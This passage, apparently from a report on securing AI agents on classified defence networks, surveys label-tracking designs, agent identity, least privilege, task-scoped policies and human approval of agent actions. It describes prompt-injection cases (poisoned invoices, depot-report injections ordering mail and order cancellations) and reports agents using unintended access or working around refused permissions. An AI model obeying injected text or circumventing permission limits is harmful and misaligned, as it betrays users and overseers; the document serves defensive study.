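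*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL's policies blocked every attack but sharply reduced completion rates. With the policies off, some injections worked. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The first model wrote a program that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave control to whoever wrote the file. Label tracking cannot fully solve such cases, because the user asked the agent to follow the file's instructions.

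CaMeL also uses more computing than an ordinary agent. Its developers reported about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to Kairos. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared CaMeL with FIDES on 17 desktop computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each. CaMeL used about 3 million input tokens and cost $5.40 in total, while FIDES used about 52 million and cost $76.07.

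CaMeL protects the program from the documents, and its policies restrict where each value can go. Girrens and Wang note that this protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps: the system trusts the initial request, an attacker can manipulate the output, and information can leak through side channels such as a program's running time.

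### Labels that last between requests in SPA

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it does not test agents that save notes. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results from one request to the next. In their example, on Monday an agent retrieves an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The agent's plan matches the user's request, but the money goes to the attacker.

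SPA handles each request in four steps:

1. A model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, question an isolated model, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat.
2. A checker works through the plan before anything runs. It computes a confidentiality label and an integrity label for every value, and it rejects the plan if any tool call would break that tool's policy. The model does not get a second try, since otherwise it could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until one passed.
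3. An interpreter runs the approved plan without changing it.
4. The system saves the results with their labels. When a later plan retrieves a result, its label returns with it.

Because the checker examines the whole plan, it can track implicit flows that FIDES does not track. If a plan branches on a secret fact, the checker adds the secret label to every step in both branches. In the ship-readiness example, sending either unclassified file would become a secret action, and the checker would reject the plan if the recipient's channel were unclassified. The guarantee does not cover side channels in the underlying computer system, and it assumes a trusted user request and correct tool policies.

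With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks stopped about 53% of all runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs without the checks and in none with them.

To test memory, Girrens and Wang split each task into two to five separate requests. Completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% when they turned the checks on. Later plans retrieved the saved result they needed in about 90% of the cases where one existed. The attack success rate was 0.2%, including two runs in which the checker had already rejected the plan. This is weak evidence that SPA stops delayed attacks, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the planning model could read the saved text directly and no label checks were running.

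For later plans, the planning model sees the user's earlier requests and a description of each saved result, but not the result itself. Withholding the results keeps injected instructions away from the planner, but a description such as "name of the source in the port authority" may itself be classified. Bell found the same problem with secret file names. If analysts with different clearances shared one SPA agent, its builders would have to label the descriptions and past requests as well.

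### Type-checked agent programs

ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, enforces the rules through the agent's programming language, Haskell, whose types can specify what code may do as well as what kind of data it returns. Each time the agent acts, the model writes a short program, and the type checker rejects it unless it has the type the developer specified. If that type is a plain integer, for instance, the program may calculate but cannot open a file or contact a website. When the checker rejects a program, the model gets the error message and tries again.

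ELBA tracks labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO gives each running program a label that rises as the program reads, and blocks writes that the new label does not permit. A program can also start a second agent in isolation and receive the result as a sealed value, which leaves the program's own label unchanged. This resembles FIDES's hidden variables, except that the isolated agent can still use any tools its label allows. The main agent can also read a result before writing its next program, so it could follow the ship from port to port, though its label would rise as it did so.

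Zhou and colleagues proved that any property the type system enforces for ordinary programs also holds when agents write part of the code, as long as all the code passes the type checker. The proof concerns the tool calls a program makes, so it does not cover timing. LIO's label applies to everything a program does after reading data, so it also restricts many implicit flows. The guarantee requires the whole application to be written in the same language. Most defence software is not written in Haskell, so an agency would have to build new software around its existing systems and trust the connections between them. Someone must still supply correct labels and policies.

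ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies. With policies, it completed 8 to 10, about twice as many as CaMeL did with its own. The two systems used different policies, so the design may not explain the whole difference. ELBA took about three times as long to run, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data.

Since the standard attacks no longer worked on the models, Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case. Whenever an isolated agent received an injection, they replaced its entire prompt with the attacker's text. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. Policies also reduced task completion under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%. This is the strongest security test of the four designs, because the result does not depend on the model recognising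 the attack. It is also a modern test of Biba's low-water-mark policy, under which a program loses privileges as it reads less trusted material.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses types to keep data secret. Text from designated files arrives in a "Classified" wrapper that the cloud-hosted main model cannot open. A separate trusted model can read the text and return a summary in the same kind of wrapper. The main model can therefore direct the work and save the summary to a classified file without seeing the summary's contents. An agency might use this arrangement to keep the information in a compartment from its general-purpose model.

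### Levels and compartments in the tests

None of these evaluations reports results for ranked levels combined with compartments. Gregory and colleagues used two labels. The FIDES tests used reader lists for confidentiality and two levels, trusted and untrusted, for integrity. *APPA* (2026) also combines a reader list with a trust level. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses three security classes, which is somewhat closer to military labels. SPA accepts any lattice, including one with labels that cannot be compared, but integrity checks caused most of its measured losses.

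FIDES and SPA can use any lattice, so their mathematics carries over to classified networks, but their completion rates may not. With two labels, the label on an agent's context can rise only once, whereas each new compartment can raise it again and exclude more readers. However, an agency might treat many documents on its own network as trusted, which would reduce the integrity failures that dominate these benchmarks. Nobody can tell from the published results which effect would be larger, so an agency would have to run its own tests with realistic labels and no exception for disclosures the user intended.

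Most useful agents will also need some way to lower a label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a language model to classify each proposed release as safe or blocked, and reports very low leakage. That result falls short of Bell's condition for a trusted subject, which requires someone to demonstrate that the program will not mix information improperly.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES by giving the model information about the labels and policies so that it can account for them when planning. A user can approve an untrusted document once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. The researchers deliberately left out an equivalent for confidential data. A person has to approve each disclosure because whether it is appropriate depends on the situation.

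They therefore measured how often the agent needed human approval. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks. The study assumes that people approve and refuse correctly. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead users to approve without looking. On a classified network, a careless approval could release a secret.

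The join can also be too low. If an agent combines three unclassified reports, the join of their labels is unclassified, even when the combination reveals something that the compilation rule would classify. All four designs would miss this because they track where information came from, not what the combined text reveals. An agency could use the join as the minimum label for a draft, but someone would still have to read the draft as a whole before it went out.

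## Identities and credentials for AI agents

Every label check compares a document with a reader, so the system has to identify the reader. US defence systems identify a person by a smart card. An agent has no card and usually acts for someone else, so a system may need to identify both the program that made a request and the person who wanted it.

### Smart cards, certificates and non-person entities

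On an unclassified network, a service member normally logs in with a Common Access Card, a smart card that holds a private key and a matching certificate. The certificate, signed by a certificate authority, links a public key to one person. When the user enters a PIN, the card signs a random challenge from the server without revealing the private key. The server checks the signature against the public key and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate. DoD's *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* (2023) makes this the preferred method for people on unclassified networks. SIPRNet users carry a separate token that works in much the same way.

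The same instruction defines a non-person entity as a device, service or program with its own identifier and credentials, a definition that includes AI bots. Such an entity may act for a person but "must be independently authorized to perform any actions". If it logs in as a user, it must meet the same authentication requirements as a person requesting the same resource.

*Access Management for DoD Information Systems* (DoD, 2024) adds a rule that a program acting as a user must have its own identity, certificate and account, and that its identifier must not also belong to a person. This instruction and the 2023 one both cover SIPRNet, but only the 2024 instruction lists JWICS. The 2023 instruction excludes systems that handle sensitive compartmented information under the Director of National Intelligence's authority.

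Under the 2023 instruction, a program that never authenticates itself is not a non-person entity. An agent that runs inside its user's login session never authenticates itself, so its builder could argue that it needs no identity of its own. The 2024 instruction gives service accounts, monitoring tools and unattended bots as examples of programs acting as users. Many agents work with the user present, so these examples do not settle whether those agents need their own identities.

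### The zero-trust deadline

These rules are part of a wider move to zero trust, a security design that checks identity and permission at each request and does not trust anything based on its network location. The department has divided the work on ordinary IT systems into 152 activities. According to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*, it set a deadline of fiscal year 2027 (ending 30 September 2027) for 91 "target level" activities and fiscal 2032 for 61 "advanced" ones. Slides by Resnick (2025), of the department's zero-trust office, apply both dates to unclassified and secret systems.

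DoD's list of zero-trust capabilities includes centrally managing the identities of people and non-person entities, and denying access by default. The director of the National Security Agency, rather than the department, sets zero-trust guidance for national security systems, which include the classified networks.

The identity part of this work is unfinished. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which already runs shared identity services, was still looking for a company to build a modernised prototype less than eleven months before the deadline. Measuring progress also takes a lot of work. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes an Army tool that compares a system's existing security test results with the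 91 activities. In a pilot, the tool did in about five minutes what takes an expert a week, and it was 89% accurate.

Completing the activities would not guarantee security. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, December 2026) covered a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform. Experts told Bernstein that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state.

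### One agent from registration to revocation

Suppose Ana's office builds an agent to search port reports on SIPRNet. The two instructions govern most of the steps below, but the short-lived token follows common commercial practice.

1. A sponsor in the office vouches for the agent, which has no passport to show. The agent receives an identifier that no other entity will ever have.
2. The program that runs the agent obtains a certificate through the department's portal for non-person entities. The program holds the private key and never puts it in the context window, where a prompt injection could lead the model to reveal it.
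3. The owner of the port-report database either grants the agent access by name or writes a rule that decides each request from attributes such as organisation and clearance. If no reliable attributes exist for agents, the owner must grant access by name, even if people get in by rule.
4. The agent uses its certificate to sign in to an identity provider, a service that checks credentials for other systems. It receives a signed token that works for one database and expires after, say, ten minutes.
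5. The agent sends its search with the token. The database checks the signature and expiry time, and a policy program decides which reports the agent may read.
6. The database logs who made the request, what they asked for, when, and whether they got it. If a rule made the decision, the log also records the attributes it used.
7. When the office retires the agent or someone steals its key, the certificate authority revokes the certificate and the identity provider stops issuing tokens. A token already in use may work until it expires, because a database that checks only the signature will not learn of the revocation.

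Registration depends on a sponsor who knows the program. If the agents on GenAI.mil had needed their own credentials, sponsors would have had to vouch for roughly 3,000 agents a day in the first five weeks. Agencies usually adapt the process they use for people, which may hinder the software's access, according to the federal *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*. Some rules suit agents well, such as the requirement that credential providers disable credentials that go unused for a set period, which would include those of idle agents.

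The time limits for removing access suit people better than agents. Under DoD's access instruction, a system owner has 24 hours to remove network access after a routine departure. After a high-risk event such as unauthorised use, the owner must remove it as soon as possible and within two business days. An agent that makes one request a second would make 172,800 requests in 48 hours. The instruction also requires log reviews at least weekly. In Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that networks need to detect a compromise "in minutes and not months". Short-lived tokens help because access lapses even if nobody notices a problem, provided the agent can't simply renew them.

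### Borrowed logins, service accounts and delegated tokens

The agent in this example has its own account, but builders can connect an agent to its user in other ways. The choice affects attribution (whether an investigator can tell who did what) and how precisely someone can withdraw access.

| Arrangement | Name in the database log | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows Ana's login | Ana | Stopping the agent also locks Ana out |
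| The agent has a service account | The agent | Stopping the agent affects all its users; removing Ana's own access does not stop her from using the agent |
| The agent carries a delegated token | Ana and the agent | The issuer can stop Ana, the agent or this one task |

Borrowing Ana's login is the easiest option to set up, and it keeps the agent within her access. But if a report disappears, the log cannot show whether Ana or the agent deleted it. The agent can also do everything Ana can do, including sending mail and approving requests. The 2024 instruction forbids borrowed logins for any program that counts as a user in its own right, although a contractor reportedly gave an agent a personal login.

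A service account satisfies the instruction and lets an agent work overnight while nobody is logged in. However, the database has to rely on the agent's own records of who asked for what. If Ana leaves the SHIPS compartment, the agent keeps its access, so the builder must add a separate check of Ana's current access before each request.

A delegated token identifies both Ana and the agent acting for her. RFC 8693 (2020), a standard for exchanging tokens, describes how to obtain one. The agent presents one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself, and the issuer returns a token with Ana as the subject and the agent as the "actor". The token can also name the database and the permitted actions. This arrangement is compatible with the defence rules if the agent also has its own identity, account and authorisation.

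Delegation gives the best record of the three, but every database must accept a token with two names. Many older systems accept only one account name, so a gateway in front of them may have to use a service account instead. The token also shows only that the agent was working for Ana, not that she wanted a particular request. If a prompt injection causes the agent to request a file, the log will contain the same two names as if Ana had wanted it.

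Revocation has to reach every token that depends on Ana's identity. The department has faced a similar problem with alternatives to the smart card. Federal News Network's *DoD memo’s use cases clarify mission impact of new policies on PKI* (2026) describes a memo on binding a FIDO2 credential, such as a small security key, to the cardholder's identity and deactivating that credential when the card's certificate expires or is revoked. The same rule would make sense for an agent's delegated tokens.

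### The confused deputy and the intersection rule

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to do something for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also contained the billing file. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

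An agent with a service account can make the same mistake. The agent is allowed to read the top secret source file, but Ben is not. If Ben asks, without malice, for everything on port X, the agent can retrieve the file and summarise it for him, and a correctly working database will record the request as authorised.

The usual remedy is to let the agent do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that each permits, then

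effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ T.

In the table, Ben asks the agent to summarise reporting on port X. Ben is logged in at full clearance, and the office lets the agent read all four documents but not send anything.

| Action | Ben | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shipping register | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read the port report | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read the radar study | yes | yes | no | refused |
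| Read the source file | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Send the summary to the distribution list | yes | no | yes | refused |

Ben's access rights, the scope of the task, and the agent's own limits each block something that the other two would allow. The agent can't include the source file in the summary because Ben has no right to read it. It can't use the radar study, which Ben could have opened himself, because the study is irrelevant to the task. The agent's own limits prevent it from sending the summary, so Ben has to send it.

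The rule fits the lattice of classification labels. A user and an agent can both read a document only if both of their clearances dominate its label, so their combined limit is the highest label that both clearances dominate. If Ben has (secret, {SHIPS, RADAR}) and a different agent has (top secret, {SHIPS}), the limit is (secret, {SHIPS}). The combined limit is therefore never higher than either clearance, whereas a document that combines others needs a label at least as high as each of theirs.

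Defence policy already contains parts of the rule. The requirement for independent authorisation covers the agent's rights. The 2024 instruction also bars people from using a program to get around separation of duties, such as by both creating an invoice and approving its payment. Applying the same principle to reading classified material would cover the user's rights. The task's rights are the hardest to define, because someone has to decide how broad they should be.

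The intersection rule does not stop a prompt injection from misusing rights shared by the user, the agent and the task. If the permissions of Ana, the agent and the task all include editing the port report, injected text can still cause the agent to enter a false arrival date. The rule also does not remove anything from the agent's memory, so a shared agent needs a separate context for each user.

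### How a chain of sub-agents loses the user

Many systems divide a job among several agents. Suppose Ana asks a coordinating agent about port X. It passes the question to a search agent, which asks a translation agent to fetch and translate a foreign-language report. If the translation agent uses its own service account, the database records only that account. The search agent's log may record the coordinator's request, and the coordinator's log may record Ana's, but an investigator would have to match three sets of records. If the translation agent serves several offices at once, timestamps alone may not identify the right request. The confused deputy problem also recurs, because the database cannot apply the limits on Ana's access.

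Passing Ana's original token down the chain preserves the name but gives every sub-agent the same power. It also hides which of them made the request. Token exchange handles this better, since each agent trades its token for a new one that keeps Ana as the subject and adds the latest actor:

subject: Ana; actor: translation agent (for search agent (for coordinator)).

RFC 8693 allows this nesting, but a database deciding whether to grant access must consider only the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. Suppose Ben uses a coordinator authorised only for SHIPS, while the last agent in the chain may also read RADAR. A database that checks only Ben and the last agent would release the radar study, which would then be returned to the coordinator despite its lack of authorisation. To prevent this, the token issuer must remove RADAR from the coordinator's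 first token and must not allow a later exchange to restore it.

A ten-minute token will expire while a job waits overnight in a queue, and the easy fixes are a longer-lived token or a service account. If a request crosses to another agency, the identity provider there may not recognise Ana's identifier. Both problems give a builder who just wants the chain to work a reason to drop the user's identity from it.

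### Agent identity standards in 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, has begun to address these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), a concept paper from February 2026, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could identify agents, delegate access to them and link their actions to a person. NIST published it for comment, and it does not set requirements.

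The proposal relies largely on standards that predate language-model agents. OAuth, the family of standards that includes token exchange, would handle authorisation, as it already mainly does in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Another standard, SCIM, would help systems create, update and revoke agent identities.

Booth and colleagues suggest identifying the agent itself with SPIFFE, a framework for workload identity. It gives a running program a cryptographic identity after checking facts such as which machine it is on and which software it is running. This avoids storing a long-lived password that someone could steal. However, workload identity covers the software and not the instructions it is following, so two copies of an agent would pass the same check even if a prompt injection had taken control of one.

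Some of the paper's open questions are central to classified work. One is how to set least privilege (only the access a task requires) when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Another is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. This resembles the compilation problem in classification. The project would exclude systems that only retrieve documents for a model to answer from, and its initial effort would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

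The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an abstract for a November talk. The abstract describes the demonstration project as still planned, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments that month. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) NIST has therefore gathered responses but has not yet shown a working design.

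NIST also asked for views on agent security more broadly. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that respondents agreed NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Many wanted each agent to have a unique credential, limited permissions and access that could be revoked at machine speed. Several of these respondents, including Okta, sell identity products, so their agreement partly reflects their commercial interests.

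Products are already arriving before the standards. Okta announced that its agent identity service has a provisional authorisation at impact level 5. That authorisation does not cover classified networks. Okta lists short-lived credentials, a "kill switch" and audit logs among the service's features, but the announcement includes no test of how quickly the switch works.

### The intelligence community's planned identity service

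Intelligence agencies share information across organisations, so an agent's identity has to mean the same thing in each of them. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified identity system for agents across agencies. Breaking Defense described his goal as a "digital birth certificate" for people, devices and agents. Other systems would use that identity to set an agent's permissions.

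Cossa argued that agents had upended zero trust, because agencies had moved from giving the least possible access to giving an agent everything it needs to work independently. Cossa saw a common identity system as the only way to make this work. It would help with attribution across agencies and could keep a chain of agents linked to its user when it crosses from one agency to another. But an agent with a perfectly reliable identity can still have too much access, so Cossa's plan also calls for enforcing detailed rules about which data each person, device or agent can reach.

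A birth certificate also suggests a fixed identity, whereas an agent can change completely. A supplier may replace the underlying model, or the office may rewrite the instructions and add a tool. If the certificate stays valid through these changes, it will cover a program that nobody has examined in its current form. If every change requires a new certificate, agencies will need to issue them very quickly. Booth and colleagues raise the same issue when they ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task.

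Cossa's office planned to begin testing its identity service in operational environments in autumn 2026. No results were public by early December.

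## Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the usual principle for limiting access: every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They called this least privilege and gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. Their main aim was to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies to benign programs as well as hostile ones.

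Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs is harder when the task is vaguely defined. Access systems mostly grant rights for a person's post, which may last for years, but an agent's task may last ten minutes.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as brigade logistics officer, and gives each person one or more roles. The role has to cover everything the post may require over a year, from stock counts to emergency fuel orders, so it grants far more access than any single task needs. It can also grant too little. If the officer has to report on blood supplies as well as fuel, the role may not include access to medical records, and a busy administrator may add it permanently. On most days a person uses only a few of the role's permissions, but an agent with the same role could use all of them within minutes.

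Attribute-based access control decides each request from attributes of the requester, the data and the situation. For example, a rule might let an agent read a stock record only if its officer belongs to the brigade that owns the record, the record is less than a week old and the officer is on duty. Such a rule can be much narrower than a role, but it needs accurate attributes. The most useful attribute here is the agent's current task, which often exists only as a sentence the officer typed.

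*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could turn written task descriptions into permissions. Noyan used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments, each task labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. A small language model was trained on 500 tasks and tested on the other 100. Exposure was measured by giving riskier permissions more weight. Compared with granting every permission, limiting agents to their department's role reduced exposure by 27.9%. Role limits and the model's predictions together reduced it by 84.4%.

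The second figure includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. At its standard setting, the small model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Before the tests, Noyan decided that a deployable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met that requirement at any setting.

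### One logistics summary, two sets of rights

Suppose a brigade logistics officer asks an agent on SIPRNet to summarise the week's fuel and spare parts. The agent could run with all the permissions of the officer's role or with permissions chosen for this task.

| | Officer's full role | Rights for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Stock records, convoy schedules and supplier contracts across the division; the officer's mailbox | This week's fuel and parts records for one brigade; last week's summary |
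| Alter | Stock counts, convoy schedules, fuel orders and the office's shared files | One new draft |
| Send | Mail to anyone on the network; orders to depots | Nothing, because the officer sends the summary |
| Duration | Until the officer changes post | One hour |

The agent can write the summary with either the full role or only the permissions the task needs. Suppose the remarks field of a depot report contains a prompt injection telling the agent to mail the convoy schedule to someone and cancel a fuel order. An agent with the full role has permission to do both, but one with only the task's permissions cannot open the schedule and has no tool for mail or orders. The injection could still put a false fuel figure in the draft.

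Moving from the first column to the second requires several kinds of limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to five parts of an agent's work: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may supply, how much data the tool returns, and what rights a sub-agent receives. A tool allow-list gives the logistics agent a stock search and a draft editor but no mail program. Limits on arguments then restrict the search to one brigade and one week.

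*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) shows that limiting which tools an agent can use is not enough. In one test, the user asked an agent to read an inventory file, and injected text told it to read the payroll file. Both actions use the same file-reading tool, so an allow-list of tools would permit either. Policies that named the inventory file blocked the payroll request. Builders may have to add such checks themselves, since *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited offered tool allow-lists but did not authorise each call by default.

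A read-only default lets an agent look things up but requires a separate grant before it changes anything. This works well in an ordinary office, where the worst mistakes usually involve deleting, paying or sending. It protects less on a classified network, because reading alone can violate need-to-know rules.

Just-in-time access grants permissions when the task starts and revokes them after a fixed period or when the task finishes. This prevents old permissions from accumulating, but an agent can do a lot in an hour, so the grant still has to be narrow. A narrow grant may leave out something the task needs. If the summary shows a fuel shortage and the cause is a late convoy, the agent needs the convoy schedule too, and somebody has to decide whether to extend its permissions.

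The agent's own model is a poor choice for making that decision. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario study in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. Agents in 2026 tests also used access that nobody had meant to give them, so limits must be enforced outside the model. Those limits need to cover every way the agent could get the same result. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent continued with another approach. Removing the logistics agent's mail tool does little to protect the convoy schedule if the agent can still save it in a folder that the whole division reads.

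### Policies written for each task

An officer could not write a new set of rules for every request, so researchers have tried using a language model to write the rules and an ordinary program to enforce them. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes an early design, Conseca, which generates a policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and other trusted context. A separate program then checks each proposed action against the policy. If the program rejects an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can try something else or ask the user.

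Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, added a way to change the policy during a task. A Progent policy is a list of rules on tool names and arguments, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. For the logistics summary, the rules might be:

- allow the stock search if the unit is this brigade, the item is fuel or spare parts, and the dates fall within this week;
- allow the file reader if the file is last week's summary;
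- allow the draft editor if the folder is the office's drafts folder.

After each tool result, a model may propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a change from P to P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, makes this comparison. Any change that would expand the agent's rights needs approval. A request to read the convoy schedule would therefore go to an approver, whether it arose from a real delay or from an injection. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

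Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives the task completion rates from the revised AgentDojo evaluation.

| Measure | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Successful attacks, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |

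Completion under attack rose, probably because the agent could return to its task once Progent had blocked the injected action.

These runs simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. Progent formally guarantees that rights cannot grow without approval, so the guarantee offered no real protection here. Attack rates were low because the policies GPT-4o wrote seldom allowed the attacks. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but that result depends on a careful reviewer.

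Progent also let the AgentDojo agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely. The results therefore show how well it stops harmful actions, but give much less evidence about whether it would keep an agent away from files its user doesn't need to see. Progent does not address attacks that change only the agent's text, such as the false fuel figure. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen a policy.

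Policies written by hand can also work well. In a matched test, *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with manual policies and recorded no successful attacks. Under attack, the agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks. But strict rules can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that an allow-list reduced completion of a small set of banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a first payment to a new payee. Both 2026 models in that test had resisted the attacks without the list, so it added no measurable protection.

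Tasks whose requirements change midway are probably the harder test. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark built around such tasks, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half its tasks under attack, roughly the same as on AgentDojo. Every GPT-4o-based defence tested caused a sharp drop in completion, although most had kept it above 50% on AgentDojo. A logistics officer's tasks often change in this way, so AgentDojo's completion rates may overstate how well an agent would handle them.

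*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a newer design that also controls where each part of a request may come from. A model proposes a short-lived "lease" for a specific action, and a fixed program decides whether to accept it. For example, a destination can come from the user's request but not from a document. If the officer names the brigade commander as the recipient, an address in a depot report cannot replace that name, even though the agent has permission to send mail.

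The checker accepted no unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks. When Zheng and colleagues treated all sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so most of its correct refusals depended on separating sources by trust. The researchers have not yet measured how often complete attacks succeed against live agents, or tested attackers who adapt to the system.

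### Mistakes in generated policies

A program that enforces access policies exactly will also enforce any mistakes in them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured such mistakes when a model translated written policies, not specific to agents, into Rego, a language for access rules, in a single attempt. The model produced incorrect code for 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that had one, and the status condition in 44%.

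In one type of error, a policy about "the assigned nurse" became a rule for every nurse. On a military network, the same mistake would turn "the officer responsible for this brigade" into "any logistics officer", so access would depend on role instead of need to know. The code still compiles, so a syntax check will not catch the error. Denying access by default limits the harm from a missing prohibition, but not from an allow rule that lacks a condition.

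An agency could reduce this risk by having people write and test a fixed outer policy for each kind of work, which a model could narrow but not widen for each task. The model's mistakes could still block legitimate work or leave the agent with more permissions than the task needs, but they could not give it permissions beyond the outer policy. Progent supports something similar through general policies that a task policy cannot override.

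### Whether people read approval requests

Most of these designs send some decisions to a person. The evidence suggests that people often approve requests they should refuse, especially when the requests are frequent or hard to understand.

The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which defends a change to the company's own coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people who are.

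In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, though these users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different approach.

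Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. Those who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since the extra actions included calling an airport to confirm a flight. Another group set standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the out-of-task actions. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task requests it saw.

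Part of the problem with user approval is that most approval requests in current products contain only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid a long series of requests.

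A harmless-looking request can also complete a forbidden series of steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the final request shows that the report contains raw invoice rows.

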